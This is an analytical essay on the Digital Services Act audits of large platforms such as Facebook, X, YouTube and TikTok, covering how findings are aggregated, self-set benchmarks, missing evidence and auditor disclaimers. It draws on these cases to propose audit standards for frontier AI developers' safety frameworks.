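Some companies had yet to publish their documents for the third round as of 1 December 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. A full count of the opinions will not be possible until those documents are published.

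FTI Consulting, which audits Pornhub, found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across the site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe alternatives and put adult users' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that reasoning. Under the aggregation rule, this conclusion alone makes Pornhub's overall opinion negative.

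Even the complete figures will be hard to compare with those of 2025, because the audits now cover more. Compact expected the third round to include the code of conduct on disinformation and the new rules on data access for researchers. In 2025 about half of the services treated most of the data-access duties as not applicable. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, may also have changed what auditors expect. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection processes with these guidelines. If the share of negative conclusions rises, stricter expectations may be the cause.

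### Why almost every service fails overall

The number of duties largely explains the negative opinions. Zornetta's table gives an average of 69 applicable duties per service. Suppose a service has 70 and each has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, as in 2025. If the conclusions were independent of one another, the chance of getting through without a single negative would be:

0.94⁷⁰ ≈ 0.013, or about 1%

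A much better service, with only a 2% chance of a negative on each duty, would still receive a negative overall opinion 76% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would receive one 51% of the time. Auditors' mistakes add up in the same way. If a company complied with all 70 duties but its auditor wrongly failed it on each duty 1% of the time, the overall opinion would be negative about every second year.

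The conclusions are not independent. One badly maintained database can cause several failures, and a careful compliance team can prevent many. Negative conclusions therefore cluster in some services, and more of the others have none. In 2025, at least two of the 23 services had none, or about 9%, compared with the 1% expected if the conclusions were independent. The overall grade still does very little to distinguish one service from another. The share of negative conclusions almost halved between the two rounds, but the share of negative opinions fell only from 84% to 83%.

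The aggregation rule gives Google Shopping and Booking.com the same negative opinion for the 2024 round, although their audit results were very different. Zornetta counts two partial breaches among Google Shopping's 64 duties. Booking.com had 80 duties, and its auditor found outright non-compliance with 17 and could not judge 30.

Of the 132 negative conclusions in Zornetta's table, 93 were partial breaches and 39 were outright failures. Booking.com and X accounted for 26 of the outright failures. The split between the two categories is approximate, because she lists an outright failure by Zalando in one table and none in another. But the figures suggest that serious non-compliance in 2024 was concentrated in a few companies, which the overall opinions don't show.

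Companies may prefer to quote a percentage, but this can mislead in the other direction. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reported that Meta's first audit had found full compliance with over 90% of those duties and complete non-compliance with none. Meta had five matters to correct and had already dealt with two, including missing information in its advertising archive. The percentage covers only the duties that EY, Meta's auditor, had evaluated. Zornetta counts another 14 on Facebook that EY left without a verdict because of Commission investigations. With these included, EY confirmed Facebook's compliance with 47 of 66 duties, or 71%.

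### Errors in the platforms' own statistics

The DSA requires platforms to publish transparency reports with figures on their content moderation, such as how many posts they removed and how often their automated tools were wrong. Until the audits began, the public had to take these figures on trust. Article 10(6) of the audit regulation requires the auditor to check whether published information contains material errors or omissions that could make it misleading.

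Zornetta examined what the auditors concluded in 2024 about the main reporting duties:

| Duty (DSA article) | Complied | Partly or not compliant | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on content moderation (15(1)) | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Report on disputes and suspended accounts (24(1)) | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Send each moderation decision to the Commission's public database (24(5)) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Report on human moderators and accuracy by language (42(2)) | 9 | 7 | 1 |

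Some of the numbers platforms published were wrong. Deloitte applied Zalando's method to the company's internal data and got different figures from those in Zalando's report. Booking.com published inaccurate totals for the orders it received from national authorities. Meta told its auditor that it had miscalculated its figures on moderators in two successive reports.

In other cases, platforms left information out. X did not give error rates for its automated systems, and it declined a live conversation with its auditor about its moderators' qualifications and language skills. Facebook and Instagram did not report restrictions on users' ability to earn money. Several Google services published combined figures for suspensions instead of separate ones. Amazon broke down its data on moderators by store, although the law requires a breakdown by language.

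The Commission's database had gaps as well. YouTube sent 14% of its decisions after its own four-day limit. Zalando sent some several weeks late, and its records contained transmission numbers that did not appear in the database. LinkedIn did not fully connect its decisions on advertisements and user profiles to the database until the spring of 2024. Its auditor could not judge LinkedIn's main transparency report at all, because the company had no documented list of the systems and processes it used to produce the figures.

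Zornetta concludes that transparency reports remain unreliable even when the law requires them and threatens large penalties. Her evidence supports this for the companies with wrong figures or undocumented systems. It is weaker for Amazon and Google, which received the same negative grade more for how they arranged the data than for whether it was true.

Positive conclusions need checking too. FTI, which also audited X, found that the company had complied with the duty to send its decisions to the database. But Zornetta points out that X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated decisions for breaches of its terms of service, while X had marked none of its database entries as automated. Comparing the two would have exposed the discrepancy, but she found that few auditors made such comparisons. Wikipedia's otherwise perfect result in 2024 included a pass on using the Commission's reporting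 templates, although the rules introducing them had not yet entered into force.

KPMG reports that negative conclusions on these duties fell in 2025, from 31% to 22% for the main transparency report and from 31% to 14% for the figures on moderators.

Deloitte's recalculation at Zalando would be easy to adapt to frontier developers, which publish results from tests of their own models. An auditor could take the raw test records, apply the developer's stated method and compare the result with the published score. This would catch wrong figures and, if the auditor had all the records, unfavourable runs that the developer left out. It would not show whether the test itself was good.

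### A grading scheme for frontier developers

Suppose a law gives each frontier developer 40 duties. One developer publishes a required summary two weeks late. Another releases a model before it has finished testing whether the model could help someone develop biological weapons. Each has failed one duty and met 97.5% of them, and each receives a negative opinion under the DSA's aggregation rule. The public cannot tell from the opinions or the percentages which company endangered anyone.

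A legislature could keep the separate conclusion on every duty and add a severity rating to each negative conclusion. EY's legend already shows whether a breach was partial and whether the company has fixed it, but not how much harm the breach could have caused. Potential harm is the most important part of the rating for an AI developer. Skipping a safety test before release would count as critical even if the company ran the test a week later, because people could have misused the model in the meantime.

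The overall opinion should be based on the worst finding instead of an average, so that good results on 39 minor duties cannot cancel out a critical failure on the 40th. It should also state how many duties the auditor could not judge. If any of those duties is critical, the developer should not receive a favourable opinion.

One advantage of the DSA's strict rule is that an auditor cannot excuse a breach by calling it minor. Severity ratings would restore that discretion, and an auditor who depends on the company's fees might be lenient. The law or the regulator should therefore specify in advance which duties are critical and leave the auditor to establish whether the developer met them.

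## Who decides what counts as compliance

Before an auditor can judge whether a company met a duty, someone has to decide what the duty requires. The DSA often leaves this open. A platform must handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. In the first round of audits, the platforms supplied many of the missing definitions, and the auditors generally used them.

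### How a company's benchmark becomes the test

Under Article 10(2)(a) of the European Commission's audit regulation, the auditor bases its criteria on the company's benchmarks, but under recital 22 it should draw up its methods without influence from the company. An auditor can do both if it treats a benchmark as a starting point that it may reject. If it has to accept the benchmark, the company influences the most important part of the method.

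The grading rules leave some doubt about whether an auditor can fail a company over a weak benchmark. Article 8 reserves both positive grades for companies that have complied with the obligation itself, so an auditor who thinks a benchmark falls short of the law can give a negative verdict. The doubt comes from recital 16, which recommends "positive with comments" when the auditor has remarks about a benchmark. An auditor could conclude from this that a weak benchmark never justifies a negative verdict.

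The company also makes the first decision about which duties apply to it. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a report in which Google's managers list the provisions they consider not applicable. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, which covers all 19 first-round reports, counts 178 provisions, of which an average of 109 per service were out of scope. Many exclusions are uncontroversial, since some provisions bind only regulators, but others are harder to explain. Zornetta's table shows 81 applicable duties for Apple's App Store but only 64 for Google Play, a similar service with the same auditor, EY. The table does not give reasons, and real differences between the stores may explain part of the gap.

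Deloitte, which audited four of the 19 services itself, also found that platforms interpreted the same terms differently, so some benchmarks varied significantly.

### EY's audit of Facebook

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a legal analysis of most of the first-round reports, uses Facebook as its main example. EY, Facebook's auditor, copied the wording of each provision into its report as the audit criterion. Where Meta had defined a term, EY added Meta's wording as "management's definition". EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and in its report EY made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no instance in which EY interpreted the DSA itself or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

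Meta defined "timely" as 72 hours for decisions on users' complaints. That may be quick enough for most complaints, but not for a candidate whose post Facebook wrongly removes on the Friday before a Sunday election. An auditor who adopts this benchmark counts how many complaints Facebook decided within 72 hours and has no reason to ask whether some complaints need a faster answer.

In the benchmark for suspensions, Meta's threshold for "frequently" starts at seven infringements in a year, after which the user receives a 24-hour block limited to a certain territory. Holznagel considers this threshold surprisingly favourable to infringers, although Facebook can still remove each infringing post. Because the auditor follows the benchmark, it checks whether Facebook blocked people after the seventh infringement but doesn't assess whether seven is too many.

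Meta did not define some terms. The DSA requires platforms to prioritise notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that regulators have recognised as reliable reporters of illegal content, and to process them "without undue delay". Meta had not defined this phrase for this duty, and EY did not interpret it. That left only the phrase itself as the criterion, so a reader can't tell how slow Facebook would have had to be to fail.

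An auditor without a clear criterion can also overlook a possible breach. Meta has to offer a recommender option without profiling, and campaign groups complained that this option was "non-sticky", meaning that a user's choice did not last. Meta complied if the law requires only that the option exists, but probably fell short if users must be able to make an effective choice. EY's report did not mention the problem. Holznagel suspects that EY missed it because the firm had not worked out what the duty requires.

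Meta (2024) announced a figure of over 90% for "full compliance with the regulation", but that figure depends partly on these definitions. Where EY relied on management's definitions, it assessed compliance with Meta's interpretation of the regulation, which may be incorrect.

The audits have nevertheless made these definitions public. Readers of the report can now argue that the 72-hour and seven-infringement benchmarks are too lax, and regulators can compare them with other platforms' benchmarks.

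### The same duty under different tests

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors examined the same algorithmic duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They presented the study at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. EY had audited the first three services and KPMG the fourth. Two of the researchers independently read the four first-round reports, about 180 pages in total. The team then recorded each auditor's methods, evidence, stated limitations, interpretations of ambiguous terms and conclusions for three groups of duties:

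| Duty (DSA article) | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work (27(3) and 38) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the audited period |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to known minors (28(2)) | Reported that the system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Took "reasonable certainty" about age to mean the age the user had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors (28(1)) |
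| Do not target advertising with sensitive data such as health or religion (26(3)) | Checked that advertisers could choose only from a list without sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested a filter that blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

Auditors using these tests can reach different verdicts on the same conduct. EY's comparison at YouTube could reveal that a setting had no effect, but its check at Facebook could not. Even the YouTube comparison shows only that the setting worked when EY tried it, while KPMG looked for evidence covering the whole period. At Facebook, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult under EY's criterion. Meta had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors, but that does not help those it has not identified. A keyword filter like TikTok's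 can catch an advertisement that names an illness, but an advertiser might still reach people with that illness by targeting their viewing habits.

Solarova and colleagues conclude that audit results may reflect the choice of measure more than differences in compliance. They also observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims that EY did not support with statistics. If this pattern holds generally, auditors who are frank about uncertainty make their clients look worse. But four reports by two firms are too few to establish it, and the researchers saw only the public versions, so the auditors may have done more than they described. The comparison on minors is also incomplete, because the researchers set out to examine the advertising ban but report KPMG's position on a different paragraph of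 the law.

The tests used in an audit seem to depend on the client as well as the audit firm. EY applied different tests at YouTube and Facebook, but its reports on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, are nearly identical, as would happen if auditors based their criteria on each company's benchmarks. Differences in the services' designs may explain some of the variation.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors add experiments with simulated users. In their example, one group of accounts has a stated age of 14 to 17 and another of 18 to 25, and both groups have the same range of interests. Each account builds up a viewing history, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor counts the advertisements related to each account's interests. If the minors' accounts don't receive significantly fewer of these than the adults' accounts, the auditor infers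 that the platform profiles minors.

Running the same experiment on every platform would make results much easier to compare, but the proposed rule for interpreting them is doubtful. With too few accounts, a real difference between minors and adults might not be statistically significant, and the auditor would fail a compliant platform. A platform that profiled minors half as much as adults could pass, although the DSA bans the practice completely. So even with a common experiment, someone has to decide what result counts as a breach.

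FTI was more open about some of its criteria when it audited X. The DSA requires terms and conditions in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". According to Holznagel, FTI applied specific readability tests to X's terms and disclosed its benchmark. Such tests usually score a text by the length of its words and sentences, so they cannot detect ambiguity in a short sentence. But X or an outside critic can repeat the calculation and dispute the pass mark. FTI also noted that X's form for reporting illegal content fills in some fields for logged-in users, which implies that a platform should not make reporting more work than necessary. However, FTI did not set out its criteria consistently, and Holznagel offers its report only as a slightly better example.

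### Checking the process or the answer

Articles 34 and 35 are harder to audit because the auditor has to assess the company's own judgement. Suppose a video app scores every risk from 1 to 5 for probability and for severity, multiplies the two scores, and takes extra measures if the result is 10 or more. For harm to teenagers' mental health, it chooses a probability of 2 and a severity of 4, which gives 8, so it takes no extra measures.

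In a procedural review, the auditor checks that the app had a scoring method, followed it and recorded its reasons. In a substantive review, the auditor also checks whether the evidence supports the scores. If the probability should have been 3, the product is 12 and the app should have acted. The auditor might also object to the scale, or to the decision to tolerate any score below 10.

Holznagel finds that most first-round auditors did only procedural checks. At YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons given for each risk's probability and severity. Its report does not make clear whether EY questioned the criteria or reached its own view of the risks. For deliberate manipulation of the service, EY inspected the reasoning in YouTube's risk assessment. It also compared the recommender system's code and documentation with the parameters Google publishes. This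 comparison can show whether the public explanation is accurate, but not whether the system harms anyone.

FTI was more critical of X, writing that it had not seen evidence that X had conducted its risk assessments "in a robust and effective way". Even this finding is mainly about how X carried out the assessments.

A procedural review can reveal problems such as a score without supporting evidence or a new feature that nobody assessed. KPMG reports that companies' methods had matured by the second round, but that documentation still had gaps and the assessment of new products needed improvement. However, a company can pass a procedural review even if its carefully documented conclusion is wrong.

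Articles 13 and 14 of the audit regulation require the auditor to examine more than the company's method. The auditor must also analyse "whether the risks are appropriately identified", whether the assessment of each risk was appropriate, and whether the company's measures "are reasonable, proportionate and effective". Holznagel accepts that the many questions about method could support reading the articles as a test of process alone. He probably concedes too much, because the separate questions about whether the result was appropriate would then be redundant.

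But a substantive review also needs a standard, such as how far a break reminder must reduce teenagers' night-time use to count as "effective".

### Interpreting the law or making it

Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the law because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA. The audit regulation only supplements the DSA, so it cannot reduce the task to checking compliance with a company's definitions. He therefore reads Article 10(2)(a) narrowly. The auditor may use the company's benchmarks to choose compatible metrics, for example by measuring response times in hours, but must decide for itself how many hours the law allows. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. Holznagel sees this as an advantage, because several parties with different perspectives would work on the same question and could gradually reach a consensus.

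The audit regulation gives him some support. In recital 24, the European Commission refers to "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation". It expects an auditor examining the protection of minors to understand which measures would be appropriate and proportionate on the audited service. An auditor can hardly do this under a contract that leaves all interpretation to the company.

The main objection is that, without official benchmarks, an auditor who interprets a vague duty in effect makes the rule. Zornetta criticises the regulation for leaving auditors to set standards and then apply them. She adds that methods developed without outside consultation may be inconsistent and lose public trust. The constitutional critique on Verfassungsblog raised a similar concern. Holznagel's comparison with courts does not answer this objection well, because litigants do not choose and pay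 their judge, and they can appeal to a higher court. If an auditor is too lenient, the company has no reason to complain, and the error stands unless the Commission or a later auditor corrects it.

But leaving the interpretation to the company does not solve this problem. When an auditor gives a positive conclusion because a platform met its 72-hour benchmark, it has in practice accepted its client's view that 72 hours is timely, without having to defend that view. If the auditor explains why 72 hours is enough, the Commission and the public can challenge its reasoning. For duties such as deadlines, Holznagel therefore has the better argument.

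The objection is stronger for Articles 34 and 35. A platform that removes more posts to reduce hate speech will also remove some lawful speech. How much lawful speech to lose in order to reduce hate speech is partly a political choice, and expertise in auditing does not qualify a firm to make it. The auditor can still check the facts the company relied on and reject a conclusion that no reasonable reading of the evidence supports.

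Articles 13 and 14 require auditors to analyse any available Commission guidance and reports from the European Board for Digital Services. On 1 July 2026, the Board published its second report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and measures against them (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). Auditors may also consult other platforms' published risk assessments and audits. For instance, if similar services decide complaints within a day, an auditor can ask why its client takes three days.

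### The Commission's guidelines on minors

The protection of minors is the clearest case so far of an official standard replacing the companies' own. Article 28 requires companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and for the first audits each company had to decide what that meant. The Commission published its guidelines on these measures in July 2025, almost two years after the first audited periods began.

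Scott and Jahangir report that Meta, one of the companies that used the guidelines as a benchmark in 2026, described them as "fully integrated" into its processes. Snapchat added access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime to the risks it assesses, and both relate directly to the Commission's expectations. The guidelines seem to have influenced which dangers a company looks for, as well as how it measures its response.

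The guidelines also give an auditor a stronger basis for disagreeing with a client. For example, when FTI rejected Pornhub's argument against age verification, it judged the company's reasoning as well as checking its procedures. Yet FTI had also failed Pornhub on this duty in 2025, before most companies began measuring themselves against the guidelines. This supports Holznagel's view that an auditor can reach a substantive conclusion without waiting for an official standard.

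Even with guidelines, an auditor has to test Meta's claim that its processes are "fully integrated" and judge whether a particular age check is accurate enough for the service. But auditors of different companies now start from the same text, written by a public authority. KPMG, which as a DSA auditor would benefit from clearer rules, also wants more guidance on Articles 34 and 35.

### Safety frameworks as benchmarks

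Several frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what results would require stronger safeguards and who decides. If a legislature copied Article 10(2)(a), auditors would base their criteria on these frameworks. They could check whether a developer had kept its promises, which is currently difficult for outsiders, but a developer that had promised little would pass more easily.

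Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards if a model gives novices "significant" help with a biological weapon. The developer sets the threshold for "significant" and could raise it next year. This year's threshold is a doubling of the novices' success rate in a laboratory exercise that stands in for the real task. Without the model, 10% of the novices succeed, and with it 19% do. An auditor who accepts the threshold will conclude that the developer did not need stronger safeguards, although a threshold of one and a half times would have required them.

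The audit regulation does not offer a ready-made answer for AI, since even its recital on large language models sets no acceptable level of risk. An outside standard for frontier developers would have to fix at least the following:

- The capabilities and harms that every developer must assess. Otherwise a company can omit a danger from its framework, and the auditor has nothing to check.
- The results that make safeguards mandatory. Developers could set stricter thresholds for themselves, but not looser ones.
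- The conditions of the tests, including the version of the model, the tools available to it and the effort testers must make to bring out a dangerous capability. A developer can keep almost any model below a threshold by testing it badly.
- The deadline for the assessment. A test completed before public release may come too late if employees have already used the model for months.
- The evidence that a safeguard works, such as how long skilled attackers must fail to get around it.
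- The treatment of changes to a framework. The auditor should apply the version in force when the developer took the decision, and report any later loosening. A company could then not cure a breach by rewriting its promise.

A regulator can write deadlines into binding rules, but thresholds and test conditions probably belong in guidelines that it can revise as models and methods change. Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation can produce rigid rules that fail to keep up with changing algorithms, and AI models also change quickly.

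An AI auditor could judge a developer first against the outside standard and then, in a separate opinion, against any stricter commitments in the developer's own framework, much as DSA auditors give separate opinions on codes of conduct. A company that missed a target its competitors never set would then not be penalised for it in the opinion on legal compliance.

Where the standard leaves a term open, the law should require the auditor to state and justify its interpretation in the published report. The law should also explicitly allow an auditor to fail a developer that met its own benchmark if that benchmark falls short of the legal duty. The regulator would need the power to overrule an interpretation and apply its decision to all developers, so that a company could not get a more lenient rule by hiring a different auditor.

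## What auditors could see and what they declined to judge

Besides a clear criterion, an auditor needs evidence and the willingness to draw a conclusion from it. Both were often missing in the platform audits. X did not produce records that its auditor requested. Most auditors documented few tests of their own, and several refused to judge duties that the Commission was already investigating. The published reports tend to list all these gaps under "no conclusion" or "limitations", although they have different causes and need different remedies.

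### What the law entitles an auditor to see

On paper, auditors have a very broad right of access to a company's data, systems, staff and premises. Under the European Commission's audit regulation, this access includes personal data, and auditors can ask for more at any time. The company must also provide people who can operate a test environment or explain an algorithm, and help auditors obtain information held by contractors, such as the guidance a social network gives to outsourced moderators.

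The regulation is much less clear about what happens if the company refuses. It sets no deadline for access beyond "without undue delay", and the auditor cannot compel anyone to answer. The auditor can use the dispute procedure in its contract or record the refusal in its report. It can also give the company a negative conclusion on Article 37 of the DSA, which requires the company to cooperate, but only the Commission can impose a penalty.

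### Records that X did not produce

The best-documented case of missing evidence is FTI's first audit of X, which the company published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI worked on it from March to August 2024 and on several duties did not get what it needed:

| What FTI lacked | Duty (DSA article) | FTI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
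| Supporting documents for the risk assessment, which it requested several times | Keep these documents for three years (34(3)) | No conclusion |
| A separate assessment of data practices that X said it had carried out | Consider how data practices and other factors influence the risks (34(2)) | Negative, mostly on other grounds |
| Interviews with the experts on X's controls, and unredacted evidence | Mitigate the risks (35(1)) | Negative, with no conclusion on two types of measure |
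| Sufficient evidence of how X processes reports of illegal content | Decide on reports in a timely, diligent and objective manner (16(6)) | Could not determine |

FTI could not judge two of the measures under Article 35, including the testing and adapting of algorithms, which is probably the most important one for a social network. FTI also wrote that it had less evidence in some areas because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged. Article 5 makes no exception for commercial or legal privilege. A company can remove commercial secrets from the public version of the report, so protecting them is a poor reason to withhold them from the auditor.

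FTI could not tell whether X had withheld the supporting documents, lost them or never created them, so it gave no conclusion in its detailed entry. But the summary at the front of the same report states that X does not preserve the documents, which is a finding of a breach. The detailed entry is more defensible, because Article 34(3) requires X to show the documents to the Commission and the national regulator on request, and X's failure to show them to an auditor does not prove a breach of that rule.

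It does suggest that X broke the duty to cooperate with its auditor. FTI gave no verdict on this because its list of audited duties omits Article 37, which contains that duty. The omission matters because the aggregation rule does not count a missing conclusion as a negative one, so a company with a damaging document may do better if the auditor never sees it. A negative conclusion on cooperation would remove most of that advantage.

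Other first-round reports contain less evidence of obstruction. Holznagel notes that EY wrote that Meta had placed no limits on EY's procedures and had cooperated fully with its requests. In 2025 Zalando was among the services with the highest share of duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, which KPMG attributes to insufficient evidence. That could mean that Zalando kept poor records rather than refused access. Auditors also have a commercial reason to describe their clients as cooperative, so there may have been more refusals than the reports suggest.

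### Tests the auditors did not document

Access does little good if auditors don't use it. To check whether Facebook confirms receipt of a report of illegal content, EY inspected a submission and found that the sender got an automatic confirmation. Holznagel finds such descriptions too abstract, because readers do not learn whether the auditors tried different devices, kinds of content or routes through the menus, or used test accounts. He saw no sign of large-scale experiments, such as sending a platform many reports and recording what it does with them. Testers had done this under the NetzDG, Germany's earlier law on illegal online content.

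If an auditor sent 300 test reports and found the same proportion of faults as EY did in its 30 notices at Google Play, the plausible range for the true failure rate would narrow from 1–22% to about 4–10%. The auditor would also find failures missing from the company's own records, such as a report that the system never registered.

X told FTI that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only within the EU, but FTI ran a simple test and found that it worked worldwide. This was not a breach, but FTI would not have learned it from X's staff. On the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, however, FTI's report lists written statements, documents and interviews as its sources. FTI was more willing than its competitors to criticise, but it does not seem to have tested much more than they did in this area.

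Outsiders often cannot tell how much an auditor tested. KPMG found that some of the 2025 reports contained a table of methods, while others did not consistently state the approach for each duty. Where a report does not state the approach, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor ran no tests or ran them without describing them.

In other cases the auditor openly limits its work. BDO, the accounting firm that replaced FTI at X, audited the period from August 2024 to June 2025. The report published by X (2025) lists 14 duties with no reported occurrences in that period. For these duties, BDO examined only the design of X's processes and did not test whether they worked. This is sensible for the crisis mechanism, which the Commission had never activated for X. It is much harder to accept for the duty to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X's managers confirmed that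 there had been no occurrence in ten months, although FTI had referred to such suspensions the year before. BDO should at least have asked why such a large platform had suspended nobody under this duty, because the most likely explanations are a narrow definition of "frequently" or a failure to act.

### The clause on algorithms

The auditors stated the widest limit on their work in the general part of their reports. In its first audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it had examined the service's algorithms only as far as necessary to obtain evidence of compliance. It added that it gave no opinion "nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of these systems. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's report on LinkedIn.

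EY justifies the clause by saying that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls the clause a white flag and replies that such suspicions are a reason to investigate an algorithm. He is right about the justification, because reading a recommender system's documentation is not enough if the system might behave differently from it.

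On a more charitable reading, the clause may only prevent readers from expecting too much when a duty is about publishing or explaining something. An auditor who confirms that a platform publishes its advertising archive, for example, may want to make clear that this does not guarantee that every algorithm behind the archive works perfectly. EY did examine YouTube's algorithms, by inspecting code and comparing recommendations before and after changing the settings.

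This reading fails for the duties on systemic risk. Article 34 requires a company to consider how the design of its recommender systems and other algorithms affects these risks, and Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms as a possible measure. An auditor who gives a positive conclusion on these duties but no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms has excluded a large part of what it is supposed to judge, and the reader cannot tell what the conclusion still covers. The European Commission also requires auditors, in Article 10(5), to analyse compliance "including as regards algorithmic systems", so a general disclaimer at the front of the report cannot replace that analysis.

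The auditors might answer that direct tests are mandatory only if they have "reasonable doubts", but Holznagel argues that research, journalism and whistle-blowers have raised so many questions about recommender systems that an auditor could hardly lack such doubts. Even if auditors may ignore those sources, their own scepticism is a ground for testing, and EY's warning about algorithms seems to express scepticism.

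### Duties under investigation

In the first round, EY gave no verdict on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's because the Commission was investigating the companies. Holznagel lists the articles:

| Duty (DSA article) | Facebook (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain content rules in the terms and conditions (14(1)) | No verdict | |
| Let people report illegal content, decide on the reports properly and tell people the result (16(1), (5), (6)) | No verdict | |
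| Give reasons for restricting content (17(1)) | No verdict | |
| Provide an accessible complaint system (20(1), (3)) | No verdict | |
| Send moderation decisions to the public database (24(5)) | No verdict | |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design (25(1)) | No verdict | |
| Protect minors (28(1)) | No verdict | No verdict |
| Assess systemic risks (34(1), (2)) | No verdict | No verdict |
| Mitigate systemic risks (35(1)) | No verdict | No verdict |
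| Keep a public archive of advertisements (39(1)) | | No verdict |
| Give researchers access to public data (40(12)) | No verdict | No verdict |

Auditors declined to judge most of the duties that made people want platform audits in the first place. EY said it lacked sufficient evidence to reach a conclusion about Facebook's compliance, because the Commission's investigations might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence" and the Commission might hold information that EY had not seen.

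*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert's review of the systemic-risk findings in all 19 first-round reports, cites a position paper from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on any duty that the Commission is already investigating. In line with that advice, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on Articles 34 and 35 in the first round. X was under investigation on the same articles, but its auditor, FTI, gave verdicts anyway.

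Albert suspects that auditors also withheld verdicts to protect themselves, because an auditor that approves a platform's conduct could face professional or legal challenges if the Commission later finds a breach. The firms give a different reason. Auditors are careful about liability in their reports. BDO, for example, accepts responsibility for its report only towards X. But accountants routinely include such wording, so it does not show why the auditors withheld particular verdicts.

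BDO gave a more detailed reason in 2025, when it declined to judge ten of X's duties. It had not obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria, so it said it could not identify all the risks or design suitable tests. This made the audit depend on the Commission's investigation, but an auditor doesn't need the Commission's criteria. It measures a company against the law, using criteria it sets itself at the start.

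### Whether Article 8(8) permits the disclaimers

Holznagel considers the disclaimers illegitimate, first because nothing in Article 37 of the DSA explicitly allows an auditor to decline to assess compliance with a duty because a regulator is investigating it. This is correct but does not settle the question, because Article 8(8) of the audit regulation lets an auditor explain why it could not reach a conclusion and does not restrict the reasons.

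But Article 8(8) excuses only the missing conclusion, and the auditor still has to do the work that Article 10(5) requires for every duty, including those under investigation. An auditor can therefore invoke Article 8(8) only after trying to reach a conclusion and failing. EY at least presented its position this way. BDO wrote in its report for X that it was "unable to test and opine" on the ten duties, which suggests it did not do the required work. The report lists them under "not applicable" provisions, with a colour code for investigations, although the duty to assess systemic risks plainly applies to X.

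Holznagel also considers three defences that the auditors could have raised but did not:

- The auditors might have wanted to protect sensitive information. He replies that the DSA already lets companies remove such information from the public report. It is no defence under Article 8(8) either, since secrecy towards the public does not prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion.
- A platform under investigation might have stopped cooperating. Holznagel accepts that this could justify a gap, and it fits Article 8(8) well, because an auditor without evidence cannot be confident of anything. FTI's missing documents are an example. EY could not use this defence at Facebook after writing that Meta had cooperated fully.
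- A company might invoke the right not to incriminate itself. Holznagel argues that this right should only prevent authorities from using the information to punish, and that companies enjoy it to a very limited extent. He relies mainly on German law, so an EU court might draw the line elsewhere. In any case, Article 8(8) would apply only if the company had actually withheld evidence on this ground.

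The auditors' stated reason for declining to judge was that the Commission might know something they did not. But reasonable assurance does not require certainty, and if the mere possibility of unknown evidence were enough to prevent a conclusion, auditors could never approve anything. An open investigation does make contrary evidence more likely, and an auditor should take that seriously before giving a positive conclusion. It can also look for that evidence. KPMG reports that the Commission had opened 15 investigations on the basis of companies' answers to 58 requests for information, and an auditor with a right to all necessary data can ask the companies for copies of those answers.

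An auditor can also reach a negative conclusion without seeing all the evidence against a company. If it finds that a platform leaves out required information in 7% of its messages to users, further evidence of breaches in the Commission's files can only confirm the result. EY gave Google Play a negative conclusion on this duty, Article 16(5), but reached no conclusion on it for Facebook. A careful auditor might withhold a positive conclusion during an investigation and still report the breaches it finds. Article 8(8) does not support withholding both positive and negative conclusions, as the auditors did.

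FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can judge a company under investigation. FTI read X's assessment of the sale of illegal products and found, without needing the Commission's files, that X had halved the risk but had not explained how its controls achieved this. FTI also stated that its report did not affect or prejudge any proceedings. This wording addresses much of the worry about liability, but a client that was fined after relying on a favourable conclusion could still blame its auditor.

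FTI's audit of X is an imperfect model. FTI wrote that X had completed its first risk assessment late and had been "non-compliant" with Article 34(1), but graded X's compliance with that duty "positive with comments" when the rules required "negative".

### The Commission's silence and the later rounds

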